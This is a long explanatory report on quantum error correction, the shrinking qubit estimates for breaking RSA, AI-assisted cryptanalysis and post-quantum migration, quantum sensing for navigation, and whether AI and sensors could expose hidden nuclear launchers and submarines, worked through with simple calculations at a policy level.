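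An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. A qubit needs a different method, because an unknown quantum state cannot be copied and measuring the qubit destroys its weighted combination of 0 and 1. Engineers therefore spread the information in one "logical" qubit across many physical qubits and measure only whether neighbouring qubits match. With three qubits, the machine checks whether the first matches the second and the second matches the third, without reading any of their values. If only the first check fails, the first qubit has probably flipped. If both fail, the second one probably has. A full code also has to catch errors in the signs of the weights, and the machine repeats the checks constantly because they can be wrong.

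The most studied design, the surface code, arranges the physical qubits in a square grid with d qubits on each side. A common approximation for its error rate is

logical error rate ≈ 0.1 × (p / 0.01)^((d + 1)/2)

where p is the error rate of a physical operation. If p is above about 0.01, or 1 per cent, a bigger grid makes matters worse, because the extra qubits add errors faster than the code removes them. If p is 0.1 per cent, a grid with d = 27 has an error rate of about one in a quadrillion. If p is 0.5 per cent, the same grid has a rate of about six in a million, so small improvements in hardware can save a great many qubits.

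A grid of that size contains 27², or 729, physical qubits. *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) uses this number in a deliberately simple codebreaking example that needs 4,096 logical qubits, or about 3 million physical ones.

Google showed in 2024 that larger grids reduce errors on real hardware. On its 105-qubit Willow chip, each step from d = 3 to 5 to 7 roughly halved the logical error rate. The formula gives a tenfold reduction per step when p is 0.1 per cent, so the chip was well short of what codebreaking designs assume.

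### Decoders that learn

A decoder is a program on an ordinary computer that uses the failed checks to work out which qubits have errors. This is harder than in the three-qubit example, because failed checks mark only the two ends of a chain of errors, and several chains can have the same ends. If the decoder picks the wrong chain, its correction can complete a line of errors across the grid and change the logical qubit without causing any check to fail.

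Conventional decoders typically look for the most likely chain of errors, assuming that errors are independent. But real errors often come in groups. For example, one faulty operation can disturb two neighbouring qubits, and a damaged qubit may keep causing errors for several rounds. A neural network can learn such patterns from simulated errors and then from the machine's own records. During training, engineers can check its answers by preparing a logical qubit in a known state and measuring at the end whether it has changed.

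According to He's primer, error correction is one of the most promising uses of AI in quantum computing. Google DeepMind's AlphaQubit, a learned decoder published in 2024, made about 6 per cent fewer errors than the most accurate conventional decoder and 30 per cent fewer than a faster one. At Willow's rate of improvement, a 30 per cent reduction is equivalent to raising d by about half a step. The gain could grow in larger codes, but better decoding does not remove the need for better hardware.

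Decoders also have to be fast, and the 2024 version of AlphaQubit was too slow to keep up with a superconducting machine, which may repeat its checks every microsecond. A decoder that takes 1.1 microseconds per round falls behind by a tenth of a second every second, or 48 minutes over an eight-hour calculation. Later steps depend on earlier corrections, so the machine would have to wait for the decoder.

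### How a quantum computer breaks encryption

Public-key encryption lets two parties communicate secretly without meeting first to agree on a key. In RSA, the receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product, N. Anyone can use N to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the two primes. In 2048-bit RSA, N has 617 digits. Elliptic-curve cryptography serves the same purpose with shorter keys but relies on a different mathematical problem. Both also produce digital signatures, which prove that an order or a software update came from the right sender.

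Shor's algorithm, which Peter Shor published in 1994, solves both problems by finding a repeating pattern. To factor 21, for example, one can divide successive powers of 2 by 21. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 6. Raising 2 to half the period gives 2³ = 8. The numbers on either side of 8 are 7 and 9, which share the factors 7 and 3 with 21.

For a 617-digit number, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer calculates the remainders for a weighted combination of many powers at once, then makes the weights interfere so that a measurement gives a clue to the period. An ordinary computer can use that clue to find the period and then the factors. According to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026), 21 is also the largest number that anyone has factored with Shor's algorithm on real hardware.

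The algorithm does not break symmetric encryption, in which both sides already hold the same secret key. Military networks that deliver such keys physically are therefore less exposed than the internet.

### The falling number of qubits

The estimated number of physical qubits needed to break 2048-bit RSA fell from about a billion in 2010 to about a million in 2025, according to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026). *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated 20 million qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Craig Gidney, 2025) estimated that fewer than one million could do it in less than a week.

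Most of the savings came from better algorithms and codes. For a 2048-bit number, the 2019 formulas give about 6,200 logical qubits and 2.6 billion of the most demanding operations. Gidney's later design needs only 1,399 logical qubits but takes longer, with 6.5 billion of these operations. In either case, an error rate of one in a million would be too high because it would mean thousands of errors per run.

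Newer estimates are lower still. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) estimates about 100,000 physical qubits, using codes that pack more logical qubits into the same hardware. The newest paper, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), puts the number at 22,593, or about 45,000 in a less favourable case. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits in which one of the two main types of error is very rare, so the code has less to correct.

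| Estimate for 2048-bit RSA | Physical qubits | Main source of the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | Combining earlier algorithms |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Fewer logical qubits, more operations |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | About 100,000 | Denser error-correcting codes |
| *Half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, May 2026 | About 500,000 | Atoms as qubits, balancing size and speed |
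| *Cat qubits*, October 2026 | 22,593 | Qubits that resist one type of error |

These designs exist only on paper and assume different hardware, so the one with the fewest qubits is not necessarily the easiest to build. The atomic design uses more qubits than the densest codes would require, because those codes are likely to slow the machine substantially. The cat-qubit design would take 3.14 days with 22,593 qubits and 1.25 hours with about 611,000.

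Real machines have been much smaller. IBM and Atom Computing each announced one with more than 1,100 qubits in 2023, and in 2025 a team at Caltech held 6,100 atoms in an array but had not yet used them to compute. An array four times that size would have more qubits than the lowest estimate requires, but they would also have to be cat qubits and work together for three days. A government could be hiding a better machine, though a secret lead of that size seems unlikely. The designs have improved so much faster than expected that current estimates are a poor guide to how many qubits an attacker will need in 2030.

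### AI and codebreaking on ordinary computers

In September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to factor an 896-bit RSA challenge number. It was the second record in 16 days, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Weis published both factors in *RSA-896* (2026), so anyone can check the answer by multiplying them. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). That is equivalent to about 1,100 GPUs running throughout.

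At 896 bits, the number is nearly half as long as a 2048-bit one, but nowhere near half as hard to factor. The best published general method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, takes a time roughly proportional to

exp[1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)].

By this formula, a 1024-bit number is about 30 times harder than the 896-bit one and would take some 900 GPU-years. An organisation with 10,000 suitable processors could do that in about a month. A 2048-bit number is about 35 billion times harder than the 896-bit one. It would take a trillion GPU-years, or a million years on a million processors, even ignoring the extra memory.

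Another method gives a similar answer. *New RSA number factored* equates the earlier 862-bit record with a 74-bit symmetric key, which takes about 2⁷⁴ attempts to guess. The usual equivalent for 2048-bit RSA is a 112-bit key. The 38-bit difference makes a 2048-bit number about 275 billion times harder to factor than the 862-bit one.

AI contributed engineering to these records, but faster software cannot close a gap of that size. New mathematics could, because it might replace the formula, and there are early signs of this for RSA. In September, researchers forged RSA signatures without factoring the key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* describes the attack as practical at 1,024 bits. The attack also lowers the estimated security of larger keys in some uses. Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, then found ways to forge signatures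 like this and to factor 1,024-bit keys with less computation, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

A potentially bigger discovery is still mostly secret. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, which handles signals intelligence, and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. Neither company named the affected systems.

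Outside experts are therefore guessing from what the NSA told operators to remove. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while RSA might serve as a stopgap. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard the same about P-256, a widely used curve, from a source he considers reliable. But cryptographers use "broken" more broadly than most people. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would count as a break, yet a computer performing a billion billion steps per second would still need 40,000 years to complete it.

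On 3 December, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The companies' statement has since made the warnings hard to dismiss as hype, but it gives no reason to think that anyone can read well-encrypted traffic today.

American classified networks may be among the least affected. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that none of the algorithms the NSA told operators to remove had been approved for national security systems. Contractors, allies and the commercial services that armed forces rely on are more likely to use these algorithms.

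### Doubts about the replacement

Post-quantum cryptography replaces factoring and elliptic curves with problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. The two main American standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking either standard involves finding unusually short distances within the grid. Both use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which saves computing time but might also help an attacker.

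In November 2026 Anthropic published an AI-discovered quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, explains that the result concerns how the difficulty of an attack grows with key length. At the key lengths in use, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical, and it also needs a large quantum computer. Keegan Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) agrees that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography.

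CIRG expects the attack to improve soon. It recommends equipment whose algorithms are easy to replace, and hybrids, which combine two schemes so that an attacker has to break both. Continuing to use RSA would be worse, because a much smaller quantum computer could break it. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices for ordinary computers, and its secret findings do not affect the new standards.

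### Stored traffic and military migration

An opponent can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once it has the means. The NSA warns that adversaries are already doing this, in a press release that Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The mathematician Michele Mosca put the resulting problem as an inequality. Secrets are at risk if

years they must stay secret + years needed to change the encryption > years until someone can break it.

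Suppose a navy's data on how much noise its submarines make must stay secret for 30 years, and the navy changes its encryption in 2030. Data sent just before the change is exposed if a machine that can break the old encryption exists before 2060, because the new encryption does not protect messages that an opponent has already recorded.

Decrypting everything would still be slow. The smallest cat-qubit machine could break about 116 RSA keys a year. Where a system used one RSA key to protect every session, breaking that key could open years of recorded traffic. But many modern systems create a new elliptic-curve key for each session, and breaking each one would take up to an hour on at most 30,000 cat qubits. An intelligence agency would therefore have to choose its targets. A mathematical shortcut that worked on ordinary computers could remove much of this limit, because an attacker could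 run it on thousands of processors.

Signatures carry a different risk. An attacker can't go back and forge an order already carried out, but equipment may trust the same signing key for decades. If a satellite or missile stores that key in hardware, its owner may have to replace parts before the key becomes unsafe. A forged signature could also help an intruder enter a command network.

The American military has had a plan for quantum-resistant encryption since NSA (2022) set out algorithms for networks that carry classified information or are critical to military and intelligence work. New purchases for these networks must use them from 1 January 2027, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. In its December advisory, the NSA tells operators to list the public-key algorithms they use and identify equipment they cannot update. It would temporarily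 let some of that equipment use stronger versions of older methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA.

An executive order from June 2026 sets government-wide deadlines. Matishak and Martin report that the most important systems must switch to post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031, and everything else must switch by 2035. Otto describes the order more simply as moving the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Some companies are moving faster. Google's target is 2029, and Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

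Deadlines are a poor measure of a military's progress. A company can update its servers centrally, but an armed force also has radios, ships and weapons that must communicate with one another and with older allied equipment. Soghoian worries that a rushed change could take important systems out of service. For networks that carry warnings or orders, such an outage may be a more immediate danger than a quantum computer.

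### Quantum machine learning

Quantum machine learning usually means training a quantum circuit in much the same way as a neural network. An ordinary computer chooses the circuit's settings, such as how far each operation rotates a qubit. The quantum computer runs the circuit many times, the ordinary computer uses the measurements to adjust the settings, and the process repeats. Because current quantum hardware makes so many errors, nearly all practical work uses hybrids of this kind.

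A primer by He lists three possible gains. Quantum computers produce random outcomes by nature, so they may be good at representing complicated probability distributions. For some quantum models, researchers have proved mathematically that performance on training examples carries over to new ones. A quantum model might also match an ordinary one with fewer adjustable numbers. None of these guarantees a better result on a useful task, and the primer finds no real-world demonstration in which quantum machine learning has outperformed the best classical AI.

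Loading data is a large part of the problem. In principle, 40 qubits can hold about a trillion weights, enough for a terabyte of satellite images at one weight per byte. But setting a trillion arbitrary weights generally takes around a trillion operations. At one microsecond per operation, this would take more than 11 days, while an ordinary computer reading 10 gigabytes per second would load the same data in under two minutes.

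Reading out the answer is also slow. Each measurement gives only 40 bits and destroys the quantum state, so the machine has to load the data again before the next run. Estimating a probability to within about one percentage point can take several thousand runs, which would take decades if each needed 11 days of loading. Researchers can avoid this by compressing the data first, but then an ordinary computer does much of the processing.

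Quantum machine learning therefore looks most promising for hard calculations on small datasets and for simulating molecules and materials, which follow quantum rules. Possible military uses in the primer include planning drone routes, coordinating swarms and detecting network intruders. Some early experiments report gains, but the primer calls the military implications largely speculative.

Finding ships or missile launchers in images is close to the worst task for quantum computing, because it involves so much data and ordinary AI already does it well. AI is therefore much more likely than quantum computing to provide a near-term advantage in the Chinese targeting networks that Senator Rounds described. Quantum computers might contribute indirectly, for example by helping to design better materials for sensors.

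### Navigating by Earth's magnetic field

Quantum sensors are much closer to military use. According to He's primer, navigation without satellites is likely to be among the first military applications to combine quantum technology and AI, and such systems are already entering the commercial market.

The usual backup for satellite navigation is inertial navigation, which measures acceleration and rotation to work out how far a vehicle has moved. Small errors add up, and even a good aircraft system may drift by nearly 2 km an hour. Magnetic navigation corrects this drift by comparing the local magnetic field with a map. Earth's field is around 50,000 nanotesla in many places, and rocks in the crust typically raise or lower it by tens or hundreds of nanotesla in patterns that change very little.

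Some quantum magnetometers measure the magnetic field with a vapour of atoms. The atoms' spins wobble at a rate proportional to the field, about seven times per second for each nanotesla in one common type of rubidium, and a laser detects the wobble. Because the ratio of wobble rate to field strength is a fixed property of the atom, the sensor needs little calibration.

The aircraft's own magnetism is the main difficulty. For a single reading,

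position error ≈ magnetic error / rate at which the field changes with distance.

If the magnetic field changes by 10 nanotesla per kilometre, a measurement error of 1 nanotesla gives a position error of 100 metres. An uncorrected 100 nanotesla from the aircraft's engines, wiring and steel parts gives an error of 10 km. Conventional software removes some of this interference with a formula based on the aircraft's orientation. A machine-learning program can also use measurements such as electrical currents to work out how much of each change in the reading came from the aircraft. Navigation software then matches a series of corrected readings to the map, which is more reliable than matching a single reading.

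The Australian company Q-CTRL reported flight trials in 2025 at altitudes of up to 19,000 feet. Its best final position error was 22 metres, or 0.006 per cent of the distance flown. In the airborne trials, the error was 11 to 46 times smaller than that of a high-grade inertial system. In a road vehicle, it was seven times smaller. Q-CTRL sells the technology, and its best result is better than a user should expect on an ordinary flight. Even the weaker results would be valuable to an aircraft that has lost satellite navigation for hours.

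Jamming a magnetometer from far away is very difficult because a magnet's field falls with the cube of distance. Moving a jammer ten times further away cuts its effect to a thousandth, while a radio jammer's received power falls only to a hundredth. Poor maps are a more serious limit on magnetic navigation, especially over oceans and hostile territory. Altitude is another, because small magnetic features fade quickly with height. A pattern that repeats every 20 km keeps about a fifth of its strength at 5 km, but only a few millionths at 40 km, where a hypersonic glider might fly. Magnetic navigation therefore suits aircraft, drones and cruise missiles better than gliders.

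It could also let a submarine correct its position without coming near the surface for a satellite signal, although the same kinds of sensor might help an opponent find it. For conventional weapons, satellite-free navigation would make a secret jamming technique less valuable at the start of a war, which would weaken one reason to attack first. But it would also let cruise missiles with jammed satellite guidance reach an opponent's launchers and command posts. With an error of 22 metres, a missile might threaten some of the exposed equipment at a fixed silo, though probably not the hardened silo itself.

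## Could AI and better sensors expose hidden nuclear forces?

A nuclear-armed state can protect its missiles by putting them in hardened silos or by hiding them. More accurate weapons threaten the silos, while better sensors and software that sorts their data threaten missiles hidden on lorries and submarines. The danger to mobile missiles on land is serious but unproven, because nobody has publicly shown that they can track all of a large country's launchers at once. Submarines in the open ocean are much harder to find, and quantum sensors are unlikely to change that soon. But Chinese military researchers already worry about American AI, whether or not it is as capable as they suspect.

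### The argument that hiding no longer works

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017), the best-known version of the argument, holds that technology is eroding states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals, so a force that is safe in one decade may not be safe in the next. In a talk of the same name, Lieber attributed the change to more accurate weapons and "a revolution in remote sensing". The argument also helps explain why nuclear powers kept competing after each could destroy the other, since a state that can lose its second-strike capability has good reason to compete. Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal.

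A standard formula shows why accuracy matters so much against silos. The chance that one warhead destroys a silo is

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

where R is the greatest distance at which the explosion would destroy the silo, and CEP is the radius of the circle around the target in which half the warheads land. If R is 200 metres, a CEP of 200 metres gives a 50 per cent chance, 100 metres gives 94 per cent and 50 metres gives more than 99.99 per cent. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, put the accuracy of long-range ballistic missiles at about 100 metres.

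The distance at which a warhead can destroy its target grows only with the cube root of its explosive power, so a missile ten times as accurate can destroy the same target with a thousandth of the explosive power. Fetter and Sankaran expect quantum navigation to become practical within 10 to 20 years. It could make missiles accurate to within a few metres if their warheads could also steer at the end of their flight. They estimate that an attack on American silos would kill one to seven million people with current warheads, but only 10,000 to 40,000 with the much smaller warheads. A leader might find an attack with fewer deaths easier to contemplate. However, destroying bomber bases and deeply buried command posts would still take large warheads, so a full attack would kill several million people.

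### From sighting to strike

Mobile launchers are harder to target than silos because an attacker has to detect, identify and track a launcher, then hit it before it moves too far.

Optical satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that these conditions occur together over land about 30 per cent of the time. But in a year of hourly weather data for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, all four were visible at once less than 1 per cent of the time.

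Radar satellites work at night and through cloud. Some can pick out moving vehicles, whose echoes differ slightly in frequency from those of the ground. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office assessed a design with 21 radar satellites that would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to develop and build. The satellites could have imaged a given area 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites, and each extra one would have cost about $1 billion.

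Radar satellites are now much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5 million to $10 million each, but satellites of this size search only about a hundredth as much ground as the 2007 design. It would therefore take about a hundred of them, costing $500 million to $1 billion, to search as much ground as one large satellite. That reduces the saving, although a large constellation passes overhead more often. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch Earth's surface persistently.

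AI helps most with identification, because no team of analysts could examine that many images in time. The main difficulty is that launchers are rare compared with other vehicles. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that software could produce about 100 false targets for every real one even if it mistook only 0.01 per cent of other vehicles for launchers. That implies a million other vehicles per launcher, which seems high if the software only has to check heavy lorries. With 10,000 lorries per launcher, it would produce one false target for each real one, which would still double the number of targets.

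Combining sensors could reduce these errors a great deal if the sensors' mistakes were unrelated. For example, if a camera and a radar each made a mistake once in 10,000 vehicles, both would be wrong about the same vehicle only once in 100 million. But a good decoy is designed to fool both sensors, which would make their mistakes related.

Software can also greatly overestimate its own reliability. In a US Air Force experiment reported in 2021, a program had been trained to recognise a single missile seen at an angle. On images of several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but estimated its success rate at 90 per cent. Image recognition has improved greatly since, so the 25 per cent figure is a poor guide to current software. Overconfidence is harder to rule out, because nobody has training images of how an opponent would hide its launchers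 just before a nuclear war.

Small errors compound when software tracks a mobile launcher. Suppose satellites check on a launcher every ten minutes, and the software identifies the right vehicle 99% of the time. To follow the launcher for a day, it has to succeed 144 times in a row, and the chance of that is less than a quarter. The attacker can search for a lost launcher, but needs to know where all the launchers are at the same moment.

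It may be easier to watch the bases and attack before the launchers leave. Fetter and Sankaran warn that detecting preparations for dispersal could create a perceived opportunity for a pre-emptive strike. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst who studies Chinese nuclear strategy, has warned that Washington might become able to strike as soon as it detected China's missiles moving, according to Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي* (2026). Dispersing mobile missiles, the traditional way to protect them in a crisis, could then provoke an attack.

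The last step depends on speed. Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive. A launcher that drives at 60 km/h for 30 minutes after a warning could be anywhere within 30 km of its starting point. An attacker who cannot update the target during flight has to cover that whole area with nuclear explosions. If each warhead destroys launchers within 4 km, covering a single road takes eight warheads, and covering open country takes at least 56. Fetter and Sankaran give similar estimates of several to a dozen warheads for one road, and at least several dozen if the launcher can use many roads or leave them. To attack 100 launchers in open country, the attacker would need at least 5,600 warheads, about three times as many as the United States has deployed.

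Halving the delay halves the number of warheads needed for a target on a road. In open country, it cuts the number to about 14, because the area the target could have reached shrinks with the square of the time. Hypersonic gliders do little to shorten the delay. Over 6,000 km, a glider arrives about six minutes before a ballistic missile on its usual path, but a ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory arrives two to four minutes before the glider. Gliders' more important advantage is that they can steer towards a target's new position late in flight.

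To hit a launcher that moves, missiles need updates during flight, which the defender can try to jam or fake. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive information after launch, because an opponent might interfere with the link or even divert a warhead. Jamming can also hide launchers from radar satellites. But attackers can also jam air defences so that armed drones can reach the launchers' patrol areas and wait there. A drone already overhead would not have to fly far to strike, though Fetter and Sankaran describe the American projects for such aircraft as early experiments.

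### How many launchers would survive?

All four steps have to work. If each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the attacker destroys only 0.95⁴, or 81 per cent, of the launchers. To destroy 95 per cent, the attacker needs a success rate of nearly 99 per cent at each step.

If the attacker has probability p of destroying each of N launchers, and the outcomes are independent, the average number of survivors is N × (1 − p), and the chance that none survives is pᴺ. For 100 launchers:

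| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker who has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all, so retaliation is more likely than not. If the defender builds 1,000 launchers, the chance of destroying them all falls to 0.004 per cent, and ten survive on average.

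The weakest assumption is that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', because a decoy or disguise that fools the attacker's software once will probably fool it everywhere. Suppose the attacker expects to destroy each of 100 launchers with 99 per cent probability, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the defender has a trick that saves half of them. The average number of survivors rises from one to about six. More importantly, the chance that at least ten survive rises from less than one in ten million to about one in ten.

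A shared cause can also make a perfect strike more likely. Suppose the attacker still destroys 95 per cent of launchers on average, but relies entirely on one intercepted communications system. The intelligence is right 95 per cent of the time, in which case every launcher is destroyed; otherwise all 100 survive. The chance of a perfect strike rises from 0.6 to 95 per cent, but the chance that every launcher survives also rises, from practically zero to 5 per cent. A reckless leader might prefer that gamble, but a careful one would want to know how reliable the 5 per cent estimate is. The attacker can't find out by testing, because the tests can't include tricks the defender has never used.

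### Decoys, disguise and concealment

A defender can disguise real launchers as ordinary vehicles instead of building convincing fake ones. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile intercontinental missile whose launcher looked identical to a common articulated lorry and weighed about the same as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran judge that even with the sharpest satellite images, no one could have told these launchers apart from the hundreds of thousands of similar lorries on Soviet roads.

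Decoys increase the number of targets an attacker must strike. If each of 100 launchers has nine convincing copies, an attacker who cannot tell them apart has to strike 1,000 objects to destroy all the launchers. Radio decoys could be even cheaper. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that generative AI could produce fake transmissions that are hard to distinguish from real ones, with hundreds of decoy transmitters for each authentic one. To avoid detection, forces can also send orders through buried cables or in short bursts.

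Defenders can fool image-recognition software with small disturbances, much as they can fool a signal classifier. A disturbance designed for one program often works on others, even those built differently. In 2020 researchers defeated 13 recently proposed protections against such attacks. But they found no universal attack, and a defender likewise cannot be sure that a particular camouflage pattern will work. Fetter and Sankaran also cite a 2020 forecast that further progress in deep learning would become unaffordable. That forecast now looks wrong, so their confidence in the defender may rest too heavily on the weaknesses of older software.

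Their better argument is that a disarming strike has to work the first time. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up as they re-entered the atmosphere, and the debris confused the Patriot system's tracking software. Engineers needed 11 software modifications before the system worked against these missiles. They had time to make them because the war lasted for weeks. An attacker who discovers an unfamiliar decoy halfway through a nuclear strike would not have time to adapt.

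Hiding also has drawbacks. A launcher disguised as a civilian lorry puts other road users at risk, and an attacker might treat civilian traffic as a target. The launcher's guards must also be disguised. Radio silence makes a launcher harder to find, but could prevent it from receiving orders, including an order to stand down.

Secret weapons programmes involve a similar contest. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model the gap between a state's ability to hide a programme and other countries' ability to detect it. They expect AI to improve concealment steadily, while detection has historically improved in jumps after a crisis exposed a failure. Their model applies only partly to deployed missiles, because the armed forces hunting them have larger budgets and fewer legal limits than international inspectors. Still, a long period of successful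 detection would not prove that the detector can keep up with improvements in concealment.

### Submarines

Navies mainly search for submarines by listening. As sound spreads out in open water, it loses about 20 × log₁₀(r) decibels by the time it has travelled r metres. If a quiet submarine's noise were 45 decibels above the background at one metre, and a set of underwater microphones could detect a signal 20 decibels below the background, the sound could lose 65 decibels and still be detected. The range would be about 1.8 km. Software that could detect signals 10 decibels fainter would raise the range to about 5.6 km. Without that software, making the submarine 10 decibels quieter would cut the range to about 560 metres.

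These numbers are only illustrative, because navies keep real noise levels secret. The ocean also bends sound, which can carry it much further than this or leave a nearby submarine inaudible.

Magnetic sensors avoid some of these problems but have a short reach. A steel hull distorts Earth's magnetic field, though navies are commonly assumed to be able to remove 95 to 99 per cent of the effect. What remains falls with the cube of distance, so even large gains in sensitivity add little range. Fetter and Sankaran collect these calculated ranges for a large missile submarine:

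| Sensor | Range | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional magnetometer | A few hundred metres | Field fades quickly |
| Superconducting quantum magnetometer | A few km | Natural magnetic changes far exceed the signal |
| Magnetometer at the theoretical limit | Perhaps 10 km | The same, with an even fainter signal |
| Quantum gravimeter | Up to about 300 metres | Very weak signal, even for an ideal sensor |

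A shallow, fast submarine can raise waves of 10 to 20 cm at the surface, but a radar satellite could probably see them only if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine travelling at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves.

AI could combine signals that are too faint to be useful individually. Averaging 100 readings with unrelated noise reduces the noise tenfold. In the simple sound model, that could extend the detection range tenfold if software could align the readings precisely. For a magnetic sensor, the cube law limits the gain in range to a factor of about 2.2. Combining different types of sensor could also remove many false alarms. But most sensors scattered across an ocean would be too far from the submarine to record anything useful, so including their readings would mostly add noise.

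These ranges are very small compared with the ocean. American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square km and remain within range of targets in Russia. A sensor with a range of 5 km covers about 79 square km, so watching the whole area continuously would take nearly four million sensors. A drone flying at 120 km/h with the same sensor would search 28,800 square km a day. Scanning the whole area once a day would take more than 10,000 drones in the air at all times, or about 100,000 slower underwater drones. Between scans, a submarine moving at 5 knots would travel about 220 km.

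The size of the ocean may protect Chinese submarines less than American ones. If Chinese submarines stayed in the South China Sea, which covers about 3.5 million square km, roughly 120 drones could scan the area once a day. China would try to shoot down the drones, and a daily sighting is not enough for an attack.

An attacker could also wait at a narrow passage. The Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, is about 250 km wide, so a line of 25 sensors with a 5 km range could span it. The attacker would then have to follow any submarine it detected. Fetter and Sankaran think an underwater drone would need nuclear power to match a missile submarine's speed and endurance. The submarine could also release hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys.

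### Missile defence and the decision to strike

Missile defence makes a nearly successful first strike more attractive, because the defence has to stop only the missiles that survive. With two interceptors per missile, as in the earlier example, each surviving missile has a 9 per cent chance of getting through. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, this defence raises the chance that no missile arrives from 0.6 per cent to 64 per cent. If the chance of destroying each launcher is 99 per cent, the defence raises the chance that no missile arrives from 37 per cent to 91 per cent.

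Shared failures affect this calculation too. If one disguise saves 50 launchers, the defence needs 100 interceptors instead of about ten. A country can also put its warheads on gliders, which fly too low for the American interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles. Fetter and Sankaran therefore argue that nuclear-armed gliders should strengthen deterrence by making retaliation more certain. Their argument is persuasive for nuclear gliders held back for a second strike, but it does not apply to fast conventional missiles that an opponent could use against launchers.

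How much a leader would risk depends on how bad the first few explosions would be. In the simple model of striking first, suppose being hit by all 100 missiles does 100 units of harm. If harm rose in proportion to the number of missiles, five arriving in retaliation would do 5 units, and the leader should strike first if an attack seemed more than 5 per cent likely. But if losing the first five cities would be 60 per cent as bad as losing everything, the threshold is 60 per cent. Better sensors can reduce the number of missiles that survive a first strike, but they don't reduce the harm of losing a city.

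This is why a leader who has the technical ability to destroy most of a rival's arsenal may never be tempted to try in peacetime, though the temptation is greater when war already seems likely. The weaker country also has a reason to act early if it believes its forces are vulnerable, even if they are not. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, describes the worry that smaller nuclear states might "go early and go massively" to avoid losing their forces.

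### China's fears and its growing arsenal

The New York Times review of Chinese studies suggests that this belief is spreading among Chinese military researchers, some of whom also expect AI to speed up American nuclear decisions. Stanciuc reports that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that the risks are a serious concern in Beijing. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said that the US lead in advanced chips adds to the concern.

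The review is much better evidence of fear than of American capability. Noude notes that it does not show AI can already locate Chinese missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones, and that it contains no official statement from Beijing. Researchers seeking funding may also have reason to exaggerate the threat.

China's nuclear forces have changed in ways that fit these fears. *China’s Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) estimates that the arsenal has grown from about 290 warheads in 2019 to 620 now, while *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the current total at about 600. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Since 2020 China has built some 320 silos in three desert fields and, according to the Pentagon, has begun developing the ability to launch on warning.

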